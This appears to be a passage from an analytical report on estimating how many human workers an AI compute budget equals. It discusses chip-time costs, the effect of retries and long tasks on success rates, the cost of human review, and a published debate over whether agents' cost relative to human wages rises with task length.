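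Calculating chip time directly from tokens shows how much these problems can matter. Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's newest chips implies that each chip produces about 1,800 output tokens a second for requests with 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and about 150 for requests with 128,000 input tokens. The RE-Bench agents used 58 input tokens per output token, a ratio between those two cases. At these speeds, writing 499,000 tokens would take one chip between five minutes and an hour. That is at most about seven minutes of chip time per human hour, compared with five hours in the price-based estimate.

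Part of that gap is real progress, since the newer chips are faster than an H100 and 2024 prices reflected older hardware and software. The rest comes from margins, idle time and differences between models. The calculation assumes that Kimi K2.6 does the work on fully loaded chips, whereas the RE-Bench agents used other models. It also ignores savings from caching. An estimate of c from retail prices could therefore be too high by a factor of ten or more, and the resulting number of workers too low by the same factor.

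Recent prices give much higher counts. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost roughly $0.40, which buys eight minutes of H100 time at $3 per chip-hour. If 80% of attempts succeed and the task takes a human one hour, the invented company would have about 7,500 workers for that kind of task. The number would be higher if the price includes a profit margin or if the task takes a human more than an hour.

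Token prices can also mislead an analyst who compares two models. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes Artificial Analysis as finding that the two models cost about the same to run on its coding tests. Astra, the newer model, needed fewer tokens.

### Agents per megawatt

The AA-AgentPerf benchmark starts from hardware instead of price, measuring how many coding agents a set of chips can serve at once (Artificial Analysis, *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). Artificial Analysis recorded agents fixing issues in public software projects, in sessions of up to 200 steps. The benchmark replays those sessions on the hardware, doubling the number of simultaneous agents until the service misses its speed target, and then searches for the largest number that still meets it.

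The first results, from June 2026, use the model DeepSeek V4 Pro at target speeds of 20, 60 and 180 output tokens a second for each agent. At least three quarters of requests must reach the target speed, and 95% must start producing output within ten, five and three seconds respectively. The main measure, agents per megawatt, is the number of agents divided by the power the chips draw. Nvidia's Blackwell chips served far more agents per megawatt than its older Hopper chips, which include the H100. Nvidia tuned some of the Blackwell systems itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the Hopper and AMD systems, which may therefore have more room to improve.

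Agents per megawatt is a number of running copies, and SemiAnalysis, which runs a similar benchmark, warns that such tests can't show whether an agent wrote correct code. To get from A agents per megawatt to workers, an analyst also needs the number of hours an attempt takes, T, along with the success rate and human task time for the same model and tasks:

workers per megawatt = A × (24 / T) × p × h / H

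Suppose a megawatt supports 1,000 agents, each attempt takes half an hour, and 80% of attempts complete a task that would take a person two hours. The agents make 48,000 attempts a day and complete 38,400 tasks. That is 76,800 hours of human work, or the daily output of 9,600 people working eight hours each.

T depends on the speed target but isn't proportional to it, because agents also spend time waiting for tools. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that testing, building and checking code took 30–58% of GLM-5.3's running time. If half of a 30-minute attempt is tool time, cutting the model's speed from 60 tokens a second to 20 stretches the other 15 minutes to 45, and the attempt takes an hour. The slower setting then yields more completed work only if it supports more than twice as many agents. The replay must also include realistic pauses for tools, since an agent waiting for a test leaves the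 AI chips free for others. SemiAnalysis's benchmark reproduces the recorded pauses, and Artificial Analysis plans to add tool execution to its own.

The power figure covers only the AI chips and their memory. If processors, networking and cooling draw another half a megawatt for every megawatt of AI chips, the 9,600 workers per megawatt in this example become 6,400 per megawatt of total power.

### Which other costs belong in c

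What to include in c depends on how the analyst measures C, the available compute. If C is a stock of AI chips, c should include everything that uses those chips during an attempt, including the agent's own calls to the model, calls that summarise a long conversation, and calls by subagents, to which some agents delegate parts of a task. Subagents' calls are easy to undercount. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main log recorded only the last call each subagent made, which understated the tokens subagents used tenfold. Correcting this raised their energy estimate by only about 5%, but the error would be larger for agents that delegate most of their work.

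If another model checks the result before anyone accepts it, the checking model's compute belongs in c as well. The compute an evaluator uses for grading usually doesn't, because grading only scores the test. Training compute doesn't belong in c either, since C includes only the chips available for inference.

Running tests and building software mostly uses ordinary processors. When C counts AI chips, c should exclude this work, although a shortage of ordinary processors could leave AI chips idle. When C is a data centre's total power or a budget in dollars, c should include it, along with the attempt's share of networking and cooling.

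Agarwal and colleagues note that engineers' time costs JetBrains more than the tokens do, and token records leave it out. The time an engineer spends instructing an agent and checking its work uses no AI chips, so it should not be added to c, but it reduces the labour the agent saves. If a two-hour task still takes half an hour of an engineer's time, the agent has replaced an hour and a half of human work, and h should be 1.5.

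## How failed attempts enter the count

The counting formula charges for failures by multiplying by the success rate p. Dividing the compute per attempt by p has the same effect and gives the compute per completion. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, defined the equivalent in money, the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that an attempt succeeds

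If an attempt costs $2 and one in four succeeds, a correct answer costs $8 on average. If no attempt succeeds, the cost is infinite. Erol and colleagues compare this cost with the price of a human expert and take whichever is cheaper, so a problem that no model can solve costs what the expert charges.

The division is right only if attempts at a task are independent, so that a failure doesn't change the odds on the next try. Somebody must also notice every failure, checking must be free, and failed attempts must do no damage. These conditions are reasonable for the arithmetic, science and competition-mathematics questions that Erol and colleagues used, because the answers are known, but paid work can violate all of them.

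### Retrying tasks that have already failed

A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Those task lengths are close to GPT-5's original 50% time horizon.

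Suppose a company gives such an agent 2,400 tasks, 800 of each kind, and each attempt at a task with mixed results has a 50% chance of success. The company retries failed tasks, making up to four attempts at each.

| Attempt | Tasks attempted | New completions | Attempts per new completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,400 | 1,200 | 2 |
| Second | 1,200 | 200 | 6 |
| Third | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Fourth | 900 | 50 | 18 |

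With one attempt per task, the company uses two attempts per completion, as the formula predicts for a 50% success rate. With up to four attempts per task, it uses 5,500 attempts to complete 1,550 tasks, or about 3.5 attempts per completion. The other 850 tasks, over a third of the total, remain undone. If each attempt at any task had a 50% chance of success, the company would still use two attempts per completion, and only 150 tasks would remain.

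Whether a company should retry failed tasks depends on whether it is short of compute or tasks. The hypothetical company from the first section can run 20,000 attempts a day. If it attempts each two-hour task once and succeeds half the time, it has 2,500 workers. If it attempts each task up to four times, it has about 1,400, so it would do better to move on to new tasks if it has enough of them. A company with idle chips and few tasks gets more done by retrying.

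METR ran each task six times, so "always" means six times out of six. An agent with a 10% chance of success on a task will fail all six runs more often than not. More attempts would therefore probably solve some of the third of tasks that were always failed, but would use a lot of inference compute.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's whole data set. An AI's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, whereas this would have happened about 60% of the time if the runs had been independent, with the success rates from METR's logistic fit. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when attempts share hidden conditions, such as task difficulty or prompt wording, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is at most 1 − (1 − p)^k, the value for independent attempts that each succeed with probability p.

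In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) measured how retries affect cost by replaying existing benchmark runs of an agent that used the OpenHands harness. The runs were replayed in different orders, and each sequence stopped at a verified success or after a set number of attempts. Raising the limit from one attempt to four increased the share of completed tasks from 59.7% to 70.0%, and the cost per completion from about $0.70 to $1.32. If the attempts had been independent, four would have completed 97% of the tasks. By these figures, the additional completions cost roughly $5 each, about seven times the cost per completion with one attempt.

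Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested many more retries. With 250 attempts per issue, a coding model of the time solved 56% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite, up from 15.9% with one attempt. The model could do a much wider range of work, but it used all 250 attempts on each of the 44% of issues it never solved. It therefore made an average of at least 196 attempts per solved issue, compared with about six when it tried every issue once.

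In Huang's replay, every retry starts from the original prompt. Many agents instead keep the failed attempt in the conversation, which changes the odds. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models the case in which the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every later one with probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then

p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K − 1)]

If earlier mistakes mislead the agent, so that p₀ is 50% but p₁ is only 30%, the agent succeeds within four attempts 83% of the time instead of 94%. A helpful error message could instead push p₁ above p₀.

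### Long tasks and the half-life model

Failed attempts cost most on long tasks, where an agent has more opportunities to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model based on METR's first results. The agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, so its success rate falls the way a radioactive sample decays:

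p = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the human task time and T is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that the agent has to get them all right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

An agent completes a task four half-lives long one time in 16, so if it starts again after each failure, it needs 16 full attempts on average. If someone splits the task into four equal parts and checks each part before the agent begins the next, each part is one half-life long and takes two attempts on average. The eight attempts, each a quarter of the full length, use as much compute as two full attempts if compute is proportional to length. Splitting the task into eight parts would reduce the total only a little further, to about 1.4 full attempts, and require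 more checks.

In *Agent Economics*, Stakenborg (2026) adds costs to the half-life model. In the base case, the agent has a five-hour half-life and takes 80 steps per hour of human task time. Each step costs $0.22, with a surcharge on longer tasks because the conversation is longer. The agent's cost also includes a modest charge for human oversight. The person costs $150 an hour.

| Human task time | Success rate | Expected attempts | Agent's cost per completion | Person's cost |
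|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87.1% | 1.1 | $43 | $150 |
| 4 hours | 57.4% | 1.7 | $195 | $600 |
| 8 hours | 33.0% | 3.0 | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 10.9% | 9.2 | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 256 | $243,000 | $6,000 |

The agent costs about a third as much as the person on tasks of up to four hours, and becomes more expensive than the person somewhere between 12 and 16 hours. A two-week task would take the agent 65,536 attempts and cost $124 million, compared with $12,000 for a person.

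Stakenborg concluded that cheaper computing can't overcome this growth, because the price of a step only multiplies the cost while the half-life is in the exponent. This is right for long tasks. On a 40-hour task, doubling the half-life to ten hours cuts the expected attempts from 256 to 16, saving as much as a 16-fold fall in the price of computing. But on tasks shorter than two half-lives, or ten hours in the base case, the same doubling cuts the attempts by less than half, so halving the price saves more.

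The five-hour half-life is also out of date. Stakenborg argued that agents could replace people on multi-week projects only with a half-life of 40 hours or more, and that reaching it would take either very expensive scaling or a breakthrough in learning on the job. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever placed that breakthrough 5 to 20 years away. Before the end of the same year, Faisal reported a time horizon of about a working week for recent models. With a 40-hour half-life, a 40-hour task takes two attempts on average. At Stakenborg's prices, the two attempts cost about $1,900 plus oversight, roughly a third of what the person costs.

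The model also gives failed attempts no value. Stakenborg acknowledged that a person can often finish a 70%-complete result faster than they could do the task from scratch, and that an agent with tests or saved checkpoints needn't start over. A reader of the post pointed out that messy tasks would make agents less viable outside well-defined fields. Stakenborg estimated that an agent would still cost one to two times as much as a person on a 24-hour task after somebody had split it into four to eight parts. But at the table's prices, six four-hour parts at $195 each would cost $1,170, about a third of the person's $3,600, and handoffs at Stakenborg's rate would add only $75. For the cost to reach Stakenborg's estimate, the agent would have to lose a lot of context between parts.

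### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Two days before Stakenborg's post, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had abandoned the constant failure rate. What changed Ord's mind was a reanalysis of METR's data by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. In terms of the 50% time horizon T, it is

p = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people.

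With κ at 0.7, Stakenborg's 40-hour task would take about 20 attempts instead of 256, and the computing would cost about $18,500 instead of $243,000. The lower figure is still three times what a person would cost. Success rates on short tasks fall slightly, from 87% to 80% for one-hour tasks. Stakenborg published a revised model the day after the original, following a comment from Ord.

Existing results don't show which curve is right. In Hamilton's tests, the Weibull curve fitted better than METR's logistic curve for seven models and worse for seven others. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's method with exponential decay, the form Ord first proposed, on a set of mathematical problems. The two methods gave similar model rankings and time horizons.

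The apparent fall in the failure rate may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard tasks and 16 hours on the easy ones. At four hours, it completes 6% of the hard tasks and 84% of the easy ones, or 45% overall. At eight hours, it still completes 36%. The agent seems to become more reliable as tasks go on only because it has already failed nearly all the hard tasks by the four-hour mark.

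A 45% success rate suggests 2.2 attempts per completion, but the agent would need 16 attempts on each hard task and 1.2 on each easy one to finish every four-hour task, an average of 8.6 per task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves can't distinguish a failure rate that falls within a task from a mixture of tasks of varying difficulty. Repeated runs can help, because runs on the same task share its difficulty. Zhao found no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the failure rate falls within a task. It appeared to rise for several of the strongest models, but in the newer data this result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times came from actual attempts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a rising failure rate, and advises companies to plan for less than a constant rate would allow.

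Even Zhao's analysis must assume that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain had 48 steps. In a later experiment, Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, and the error rate returned to that of a short chain. This supports splitting long work into checked parts, whichever curve is right, although arithmetic chains are much simpler than the work agents do. Analysts who need p for long tasks should use success rates measured at that length where they exist, because the curves differ most for long tasks.

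### The cost of checking

Splitting a task saves compute only if somebody can tell whether each part is right. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to check each attempt at a two-hour task, and half the attempts succeed. In an eight-hour day, one checker gets through 32 attempts and accepts 16 of them. Those 16 completions represent 32 hours of human work, the output of four people. More chips would not raise that number, because the checker has no time left. If r is the time it takes to check an attempt, then

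human-equivalent workers per full-time checker = p × h / r

The hypothetical company would need 625 full-time checkers for its 20,000 daily attempts. At a 50% success rate, those attempts would do the work of 2,500 people, so subtracting the checkers leaves a net gain of 1,875 people's work.

Automatic checks remove this limit. Brown and colleagues point to coding and formal proofs, where a computer can verify answers and every additional problem the model solves is a real gain. But a test catches only the faults its author anticipated. METR found that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole than when a program scores it.

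Office work can seldom be tested automatically, and reviewing it can take hours. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals in 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work. Other experts then compared results from models and people without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks in the main comparison, a task took a person 404 minutes on average and cost $361. Reviewing a model's result took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86.

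Without any allowance for quality or review, GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the person and 474 times cheaper. Patwardhan and colleagues then considered an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. If w is the share of comparisons that the model wins, the expected time is

model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

GPT-5 won 39% of the time. If the expert tries the model once and redoes the task when the result isn't good enough, the average task takes about 4.5 minutes of model time, 109 minutes of review and 246 minutes of the expert's own work. The total is about six hours, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without the model and the work 1.18 times cheaper. If the expert instead keeps asking the model until a result is good enough, the expected time is the model and review time divided by the 39% win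 rate. That makes the expert 1.39 times as fast and the work 1.63 times cheaper.

Compute accounts for less than a dollar of the roughly $307 that a task costs with one try, so a higher win rate would lower the cost much more than free compute would. In the table below, the rows for 80% and 100% are hypothetical and assume GPT-5's speed.

| Win rate | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with unlimited tries |
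|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Using GPT-4o would have made the expert slower than working alone, and retrying would have made the expert slower still. To save time, a model needs a win rate above about 28%, which is the model and review time divided by the time the human takes alone. GPT-5 is now an old model, but even a model that won every time would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast if each review still took 109 minutes. By the formula for checkers, one full-time reviewer of GPT-5's work supports about 1.4 human-equivalent workers.

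In some ways, the method understates how much the models help. It assumes an expert redoes every task on which the model doesn't win, but when other experts rated GPT-5's losing results, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and they called only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only that share of the results that didn't win, trying the model once would make the work about 2.2 times faster instead of 1.12 times. Patwardhan and colleagues add that people's work usually needs review too, and that a professional would improve the prompt after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

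The calculation for unlimited tries also favors the model because it applies the same win rate to every new try. If the model can never do some of the tasks, the expert will keep reviewing failures on those tasks. METR, in a 2026 review of ways to measure agents, observes that both GDPval's method and cost-of-pass assign each task to a model or a person by a fixed rule. Neither measures what a model and a person could do by working on a task together.

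### Errors that nobody notices

Checkers make mistakes too, and retries give them more chances to accept a wrong result. In the earlier example of 2,400 tasks, if the checker accepts 5% of wrong results, one attempt per task leaves about 60 wrong results among the 1,260 accepted, or just under 5%. With up to four attempts, about 185 of the 1,708 accepted results are wrong, or nearly 11%. Most of these come from tasks the agent can never do, since the checker has up to four chances to accept a wrong result for each one.

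If a wrong result were merely worthless, counting it as a completion would inflate the number of workers by 5% in one case and 12% in the other. But some wrong results do damage. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval to be catastrophic, meaning errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. That is at most 1.8% of all its results. Patwardhan and colleagues reported these figures but left the damage from such mistakes out of their ratios.

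With one try and a review, GPT-5 saved about $54 per task. If the reviewer missed every catastrophic error, an average loss of $3,000 per error would cancel the saving. If the reviewer caught nine out of ten, the loss would have to average $30,000. An employer who skipped the review would save about $360 per task, and an average loss of $20,000 per catastrophic error would cancel that, before counting results that were bad but not catastrophic. These thresholds assume that people never make catastrophic errors. If they do, only the agent's additional errors count against it.

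More generally, let V be the value of a correct result, k the cost of an attempt, q the chance of an error that nobody notices, and L the loss it causes. An attempt is worth making only if

p × V − k > q × L

Suppose a correct result is worth $300, the agent succeeds 98% of the time, and the other 2% of attempts contain unnoticed errors that cost $20,000 each. The average attempt produces $294 of value and $400 of losses. Under the counting formula, the agent would still get credit for 98% of the human task time, so using more chips would increase both the company's apparent number of workers and its losses.

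An agent can do such work unchecked only if it almost never fails, which limits it to very short tasks. In the half-life model, an agent's 99% time horizon, the human task time at which it succeeds 99% of the time, is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of roughly four minutes. Ord now considers such figures deeply uncertain, because the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks.

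## Whether AI work costs more per hour as tasks get longer

An analyst can use the cost ratio to convert a company's AI budget into an equivalent number of workers. The ratio is the cost of running an agent on a task divided by what a person would earn for doing it. Suppose a company spends $1 million a day on agents, and people who could do the same work earn $120 an hour. If the cost ratio is 3%, the company pays $3.60 for work that would take a person an hour, and the budget covers the daily output of about 34,700 people. If the ratio is 100%, the budget covers the output of about 1,040 people, the same number the company could have hired with that money.

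If the ratio is the same for short and long tasks, one conversion works for both. If it rises with length, the same budget could be worth tens of thousands of workers on one-hour jobs and only a thousand on week-long ones. A review of capability measures by METR (2026) gives the condition for a constant ratio. Let s_A(x) be the score an agent reaches with a budget of x, and s_H(x) the score a person reaches with the same money. The ratio is constant only if, for some fixed number k,

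s_A(x) = s_H(kx)

The agent then needs 1/k of the person's budget at every level of performance. METR's review assumes that agents' curves usually flatten sooner than people's. If so, the ratio rises. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that, on one optimisation task, agents matched a person with the same money only up to budgets of $0 to $3,300.

### Ord's hourly cost

In December 2025, Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that time horizons could keep growing while agents became less affordable. By Ord's figures, models had grown 4,000-fold in seven years and used about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, though efficiency gains offset some of the cost. If horizons and costs per task both tripled every year, the cost of agents relative to people would stay the same. If costs grew faster than horizons, METR's trend would increasingly show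 what agents can do regardless of price, which Ord compared to Formula 1.

Ord defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of using it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The hours are the time the task takes a human, so a model that costs $20 to run on a two-hour task has an hourly cost of $10.

METR's total spending on its tests couldn't supply these costs, because METR lets agents keep working long after their results stop improving. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows the time horizon each model reaches as its spending per task increases. Both axes are logarithmic. If x is the spending, T the horizon and r the hourly cost, then T = x/r, so

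log T = log x − log r

Each hourly cost is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1, and lower costs lie further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the line that just touches the model's curve. The model is cheapest per hour at the point where they touch, which Ord called the sweet spot. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon before that point and less than doubles it afterward. Ord also marked a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to 0.1, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

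| Model | Point on the curve | Hourly cost | Share of a person's $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute horizon | $13 | 11% |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour horizon | $120 | 100% |
| o3 | Full 1.5-hour horizon | $350 | 292% |

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and he expected practical uses of agents to fall further behind METR's trend.

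Ord also listed reasons for caution. The chart's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models appeared to be estimates based on the older o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. A second METR chart, which measured tokens instead of dollars, showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. Ord had data on only a few models and hadn't calculated a trend line or plotted hourly cost against release date. Some curves also jumped at the end because those models don't give their answer until the last moment.

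### Larger tasks or more compute for the same task

AI agents can cost more per task without costing more relative to people. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separated two reasons why agents spend more. They may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be spending more relative to what a person would cost.

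For example, an agent that costs $4 to run on a one-hour task and $40 on a ten-hour task costs $4 per hour of human work on both. If a company moves it from the short tasks to the long ones on the same budget, the agent completes a tenth as many tasks, but each represents ten times as much human work, so it still counts as the same number of workers. If the agent instead cost $40 to run on the one-hour task, the company would get a tenth as many workers for its money.

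Greenblatt expected an agent's costs to rise in proportion to a person's up to some task length, after which extra compute would help less and less. In fields where answers are easy to check, for instance, doubling the length of task an agent can complete might take eight times the compute. The ratio of the agent's cost to a person's would then quadruple, and the number of AI workers per dollar would fall by three quarters. Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 had come mainly from models that could do longer tasks at a similar cost ratio, but illustrated the argument with invented data.

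Ord replied in the comments that the early parts of METR's curves looked even better than Greenblatt assumed, with the horizon of some models growing as fast as the fifth power of compute. But the curves of several OpenAI models crossed, so a newer model could cost more than an older one at the same horizon. Greenblatt answered that the curves show what happens when someone cuts a run short, not the best an agent could do with a small budget. GPT-5, for example, tends to leave part of a task until its budget is nearly gone, so it scores badly when a run ends early. Ord accepted this, and METR makes a similar point in its review, adding that agents and people should ideally know their budgets in advance, because someone with a day to work plans differently from someone with a week.

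Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute partly support Greenblatt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared successive models on six benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six. On tasks they could solve, they used fewer output tokens than older models on four benchmarks, with no clear change on the other two. The pattern was similar when the researchers included only tasks that every model could solve. The gains therefore don't seem to come from using more tokens on the same task. The comparison leaves out token prices, though.

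### The Redwood Research reply

In March 2026 Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a reply to Ord on its blog, based on METR's public data. For each model, Redwood took successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon, and divided the cost of each run by the cost of having a human do the task. The ratio was typically about 3% for the leading models of the time, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among successful runs, longer tasks didn't have higher ratios than shorter ones either.

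The reply also challenges Ord's arithmetic. METR calculates a horizon from an agent's results on tasks of every length, including tasks much longer than the horizon itself. Under the chart's spending limit, every run that would have gone over counts as a failure. Long tasks cost the most, so they fail first, and this lowers the calculated horizon even if tasks at the original horizon still fit within the limit.

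Suppose an agent always spends $4 per hour of human task time and has a two-hour horizon, which depends partly on its successes on some eight-hour tasks. A $10 limit covers a two-hour task, which costs $8, but the eight-hour successes cost $32 each, so they become failures and the horizon falls below two hours. The chart shows the full horizon only once the limit reaches $32. Dividing $32 by two hours gives an hourly cost of $16, four times what the agent actually spends.

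GPT-5 shows the same effect. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a spending limit of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Above $10, most of the growth in its horizon came from tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours. By the reply's estimate, Ord's method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

The objection is valid because a spending limit is not the cost of a typical run, but it explains only part of the disagreement about GPT-5. Ord's figure of $120 an hour at a two-hour horizon implies a spending limit of $240, over twenty times the $10 or so in the reply. The remaining difference probably comes from the data. Ord's chart used prices based on o1, and METR's newer measurements raised GPT-5's full horizon to about three and a half hours, so a two-hour horizon is no longer near the model's maximum.

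### What failed runs add

The 3% figure covers only successful runs, which may be cheaper because agents may succeed on the long tasks that happen to need little work and fail on the rest. The reply acknowledges this and checks it in two ways. At the 80% horizon, where agents complete most tasks, ratios stayed well below 100%, although o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive. Including failed runs raised the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which cost a lot to run on tasks they fail. The ratio changed little for most other models, and there was still no upward trend.

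Counting AI workers by completed tasks requires the cost per completion, which is higher than the median cost per attempt, even when that median includes failures. At the 50% horizon, where half of attempts fail, the cost ratio doubles from 3% to 6% if failed runs cost the same as successful ones. But failed runs often cost more. Agarwal and colleagues cite several studies in which this was true of coding agents, partly because the agents viewed the same files repeatedly and got stuck in retry loops.

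On long tasks, failed runs can cost much more than successful ones. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 difficult tasks, from repairing scientific software to reproducing published experiments. GPT-6 Astra's runs cost an average of $101 on the tasks it solved and $664 on those it didn't. If failures cost that much more than successes at the 50% horizon, a 3% cost ratio for successful runs becomes about 23% per completion.

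An employer can reduce this cost by stopping runs early. The reply estimated how much progress would slow if companies limited spending to a fraction of human cost. For each model, it multiplied the chance of completing a task by the chance that a successful run would stay within the limit, and found the longest task for which the result was at least 50%. The length of that task, the affordable horizon, doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was a quarter of human cost, a thirty-second of it, or nonexistent. The tightest limits excluded some models, but enough recent ones remained to keep the growth rate about the same.

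This result also limits how much failed runs can add to the cost. If a company stops every run at 1/32 of human cost and half the runs succeed, each completion, including the cost of failures, averages at most 1/16 of what a person would cost. To set the limit, the company must know roughly how long the task would take a person. The estimate comes from runs in which agents weren't trying to save money, so agents told about the limit might do better.

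In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra cost $838 per solved task. According to the checkpoint scores, it solved 34 of its 36 solved tasks within the first hour of a run. Across all the models, the first hour accounted for only 18% of spending, because agents resend a longer history at every step. If Astra's spending followed that pattern, a one-hour limit would have cut its cost per solved task to about $160 and lost two solutions. The same limit would be a poor choice for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, which took a median of two hours to solve a task.

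The reply's method of pricing runs probably overstates what agents cost. For most runs, METR's data gives only total tokens, so the analysis multiplied that total by the simple average of the input and output prices. This assumes that agents write as many tokens as they read, but the RE-Bench agents read 58 tokens for each one they wrote. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, an equal split would average $30 per million tokens, while the RE-Bench mix would average about $11 even without a discount for caching. However, the method was roughly right for the few tasks on which METR had recorded actual costs. Differences between harnesses could also affect individual models, though they would have to change costs several times over to hide a trend.

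### The falling price of a fixed capability

A high cost at the frontier may not last. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used benchmark results and token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how the cost of running a benchmark changed for models with the same score. Among models that offered the best results for their price, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and more competition between providers, they attributed about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms.

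The evidence is weaker for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three benchmarks that tests software work, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year. The estimate used only 13 data points, so its 90% confidence interval ran from a 32-fold fall to an increase of almost 50%.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold at once. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much to achieve.

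Larger tasks can't explain that increase, because each benchmark's questions stayed the same and would have taken a person as long to answer in 2025 as in 2024. For these questions, the best models did become more expensive relative to people, as Ord feared. Higher spending contributed more to progress on some benchmarks than on others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores improved only about half as fast once the researchers held cost constant. On software and competition mathematics, models under a tight budget improved almost as quickly as the best ones.

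Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) applies the falling prices to Ord's argument. Ord looked only at models that were among the best at release, and so missed how quickly cheaper models catch up. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones do particularly well on benchmarks but are more brittle elsewhere, so costs for real work may fall more slowly.

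Suppose agents cost as much as people when they first become able to do a certain month-long project. The hypothetical company's $1 million a day would then buy the work of about 1,040 people on such projects. If the cost falls 5- to 10-fold over the next year, the same budget would buy the work of 5,200 to 10,400 people, even if newer, more expensive models are by then used for longer projects.

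### Which cost ratio to use

For tasks near an agent's 50% horizon, the number of workers depends heavily on how the analyst treats failures. The table applies the estimates to a budget of $1 million a day and a human wage of $120 an hour.

| Basis for the estimate | Cost ratio | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only, as in the reply | 3% | 34,700 |
| Failed runs cost the same as successful ones | 6% | 17,400 |
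| Runs stop at 1/32 of human cost, and half succeed | At most 6.25% | At least 16,700 |
| Failed runs cost 6.6 times as much | 23% | 4,600 |
| Ord's estimate for GPT-5 at two hours | 100% | 1,040 |

The last row is the least reliable because it combines o1-based prices with a spending limit far above the cost of a typical run. Ratios of 6% to 23% are more reasonable for the models in METR's data, and a company that limits its spending well could achieve lower ones.

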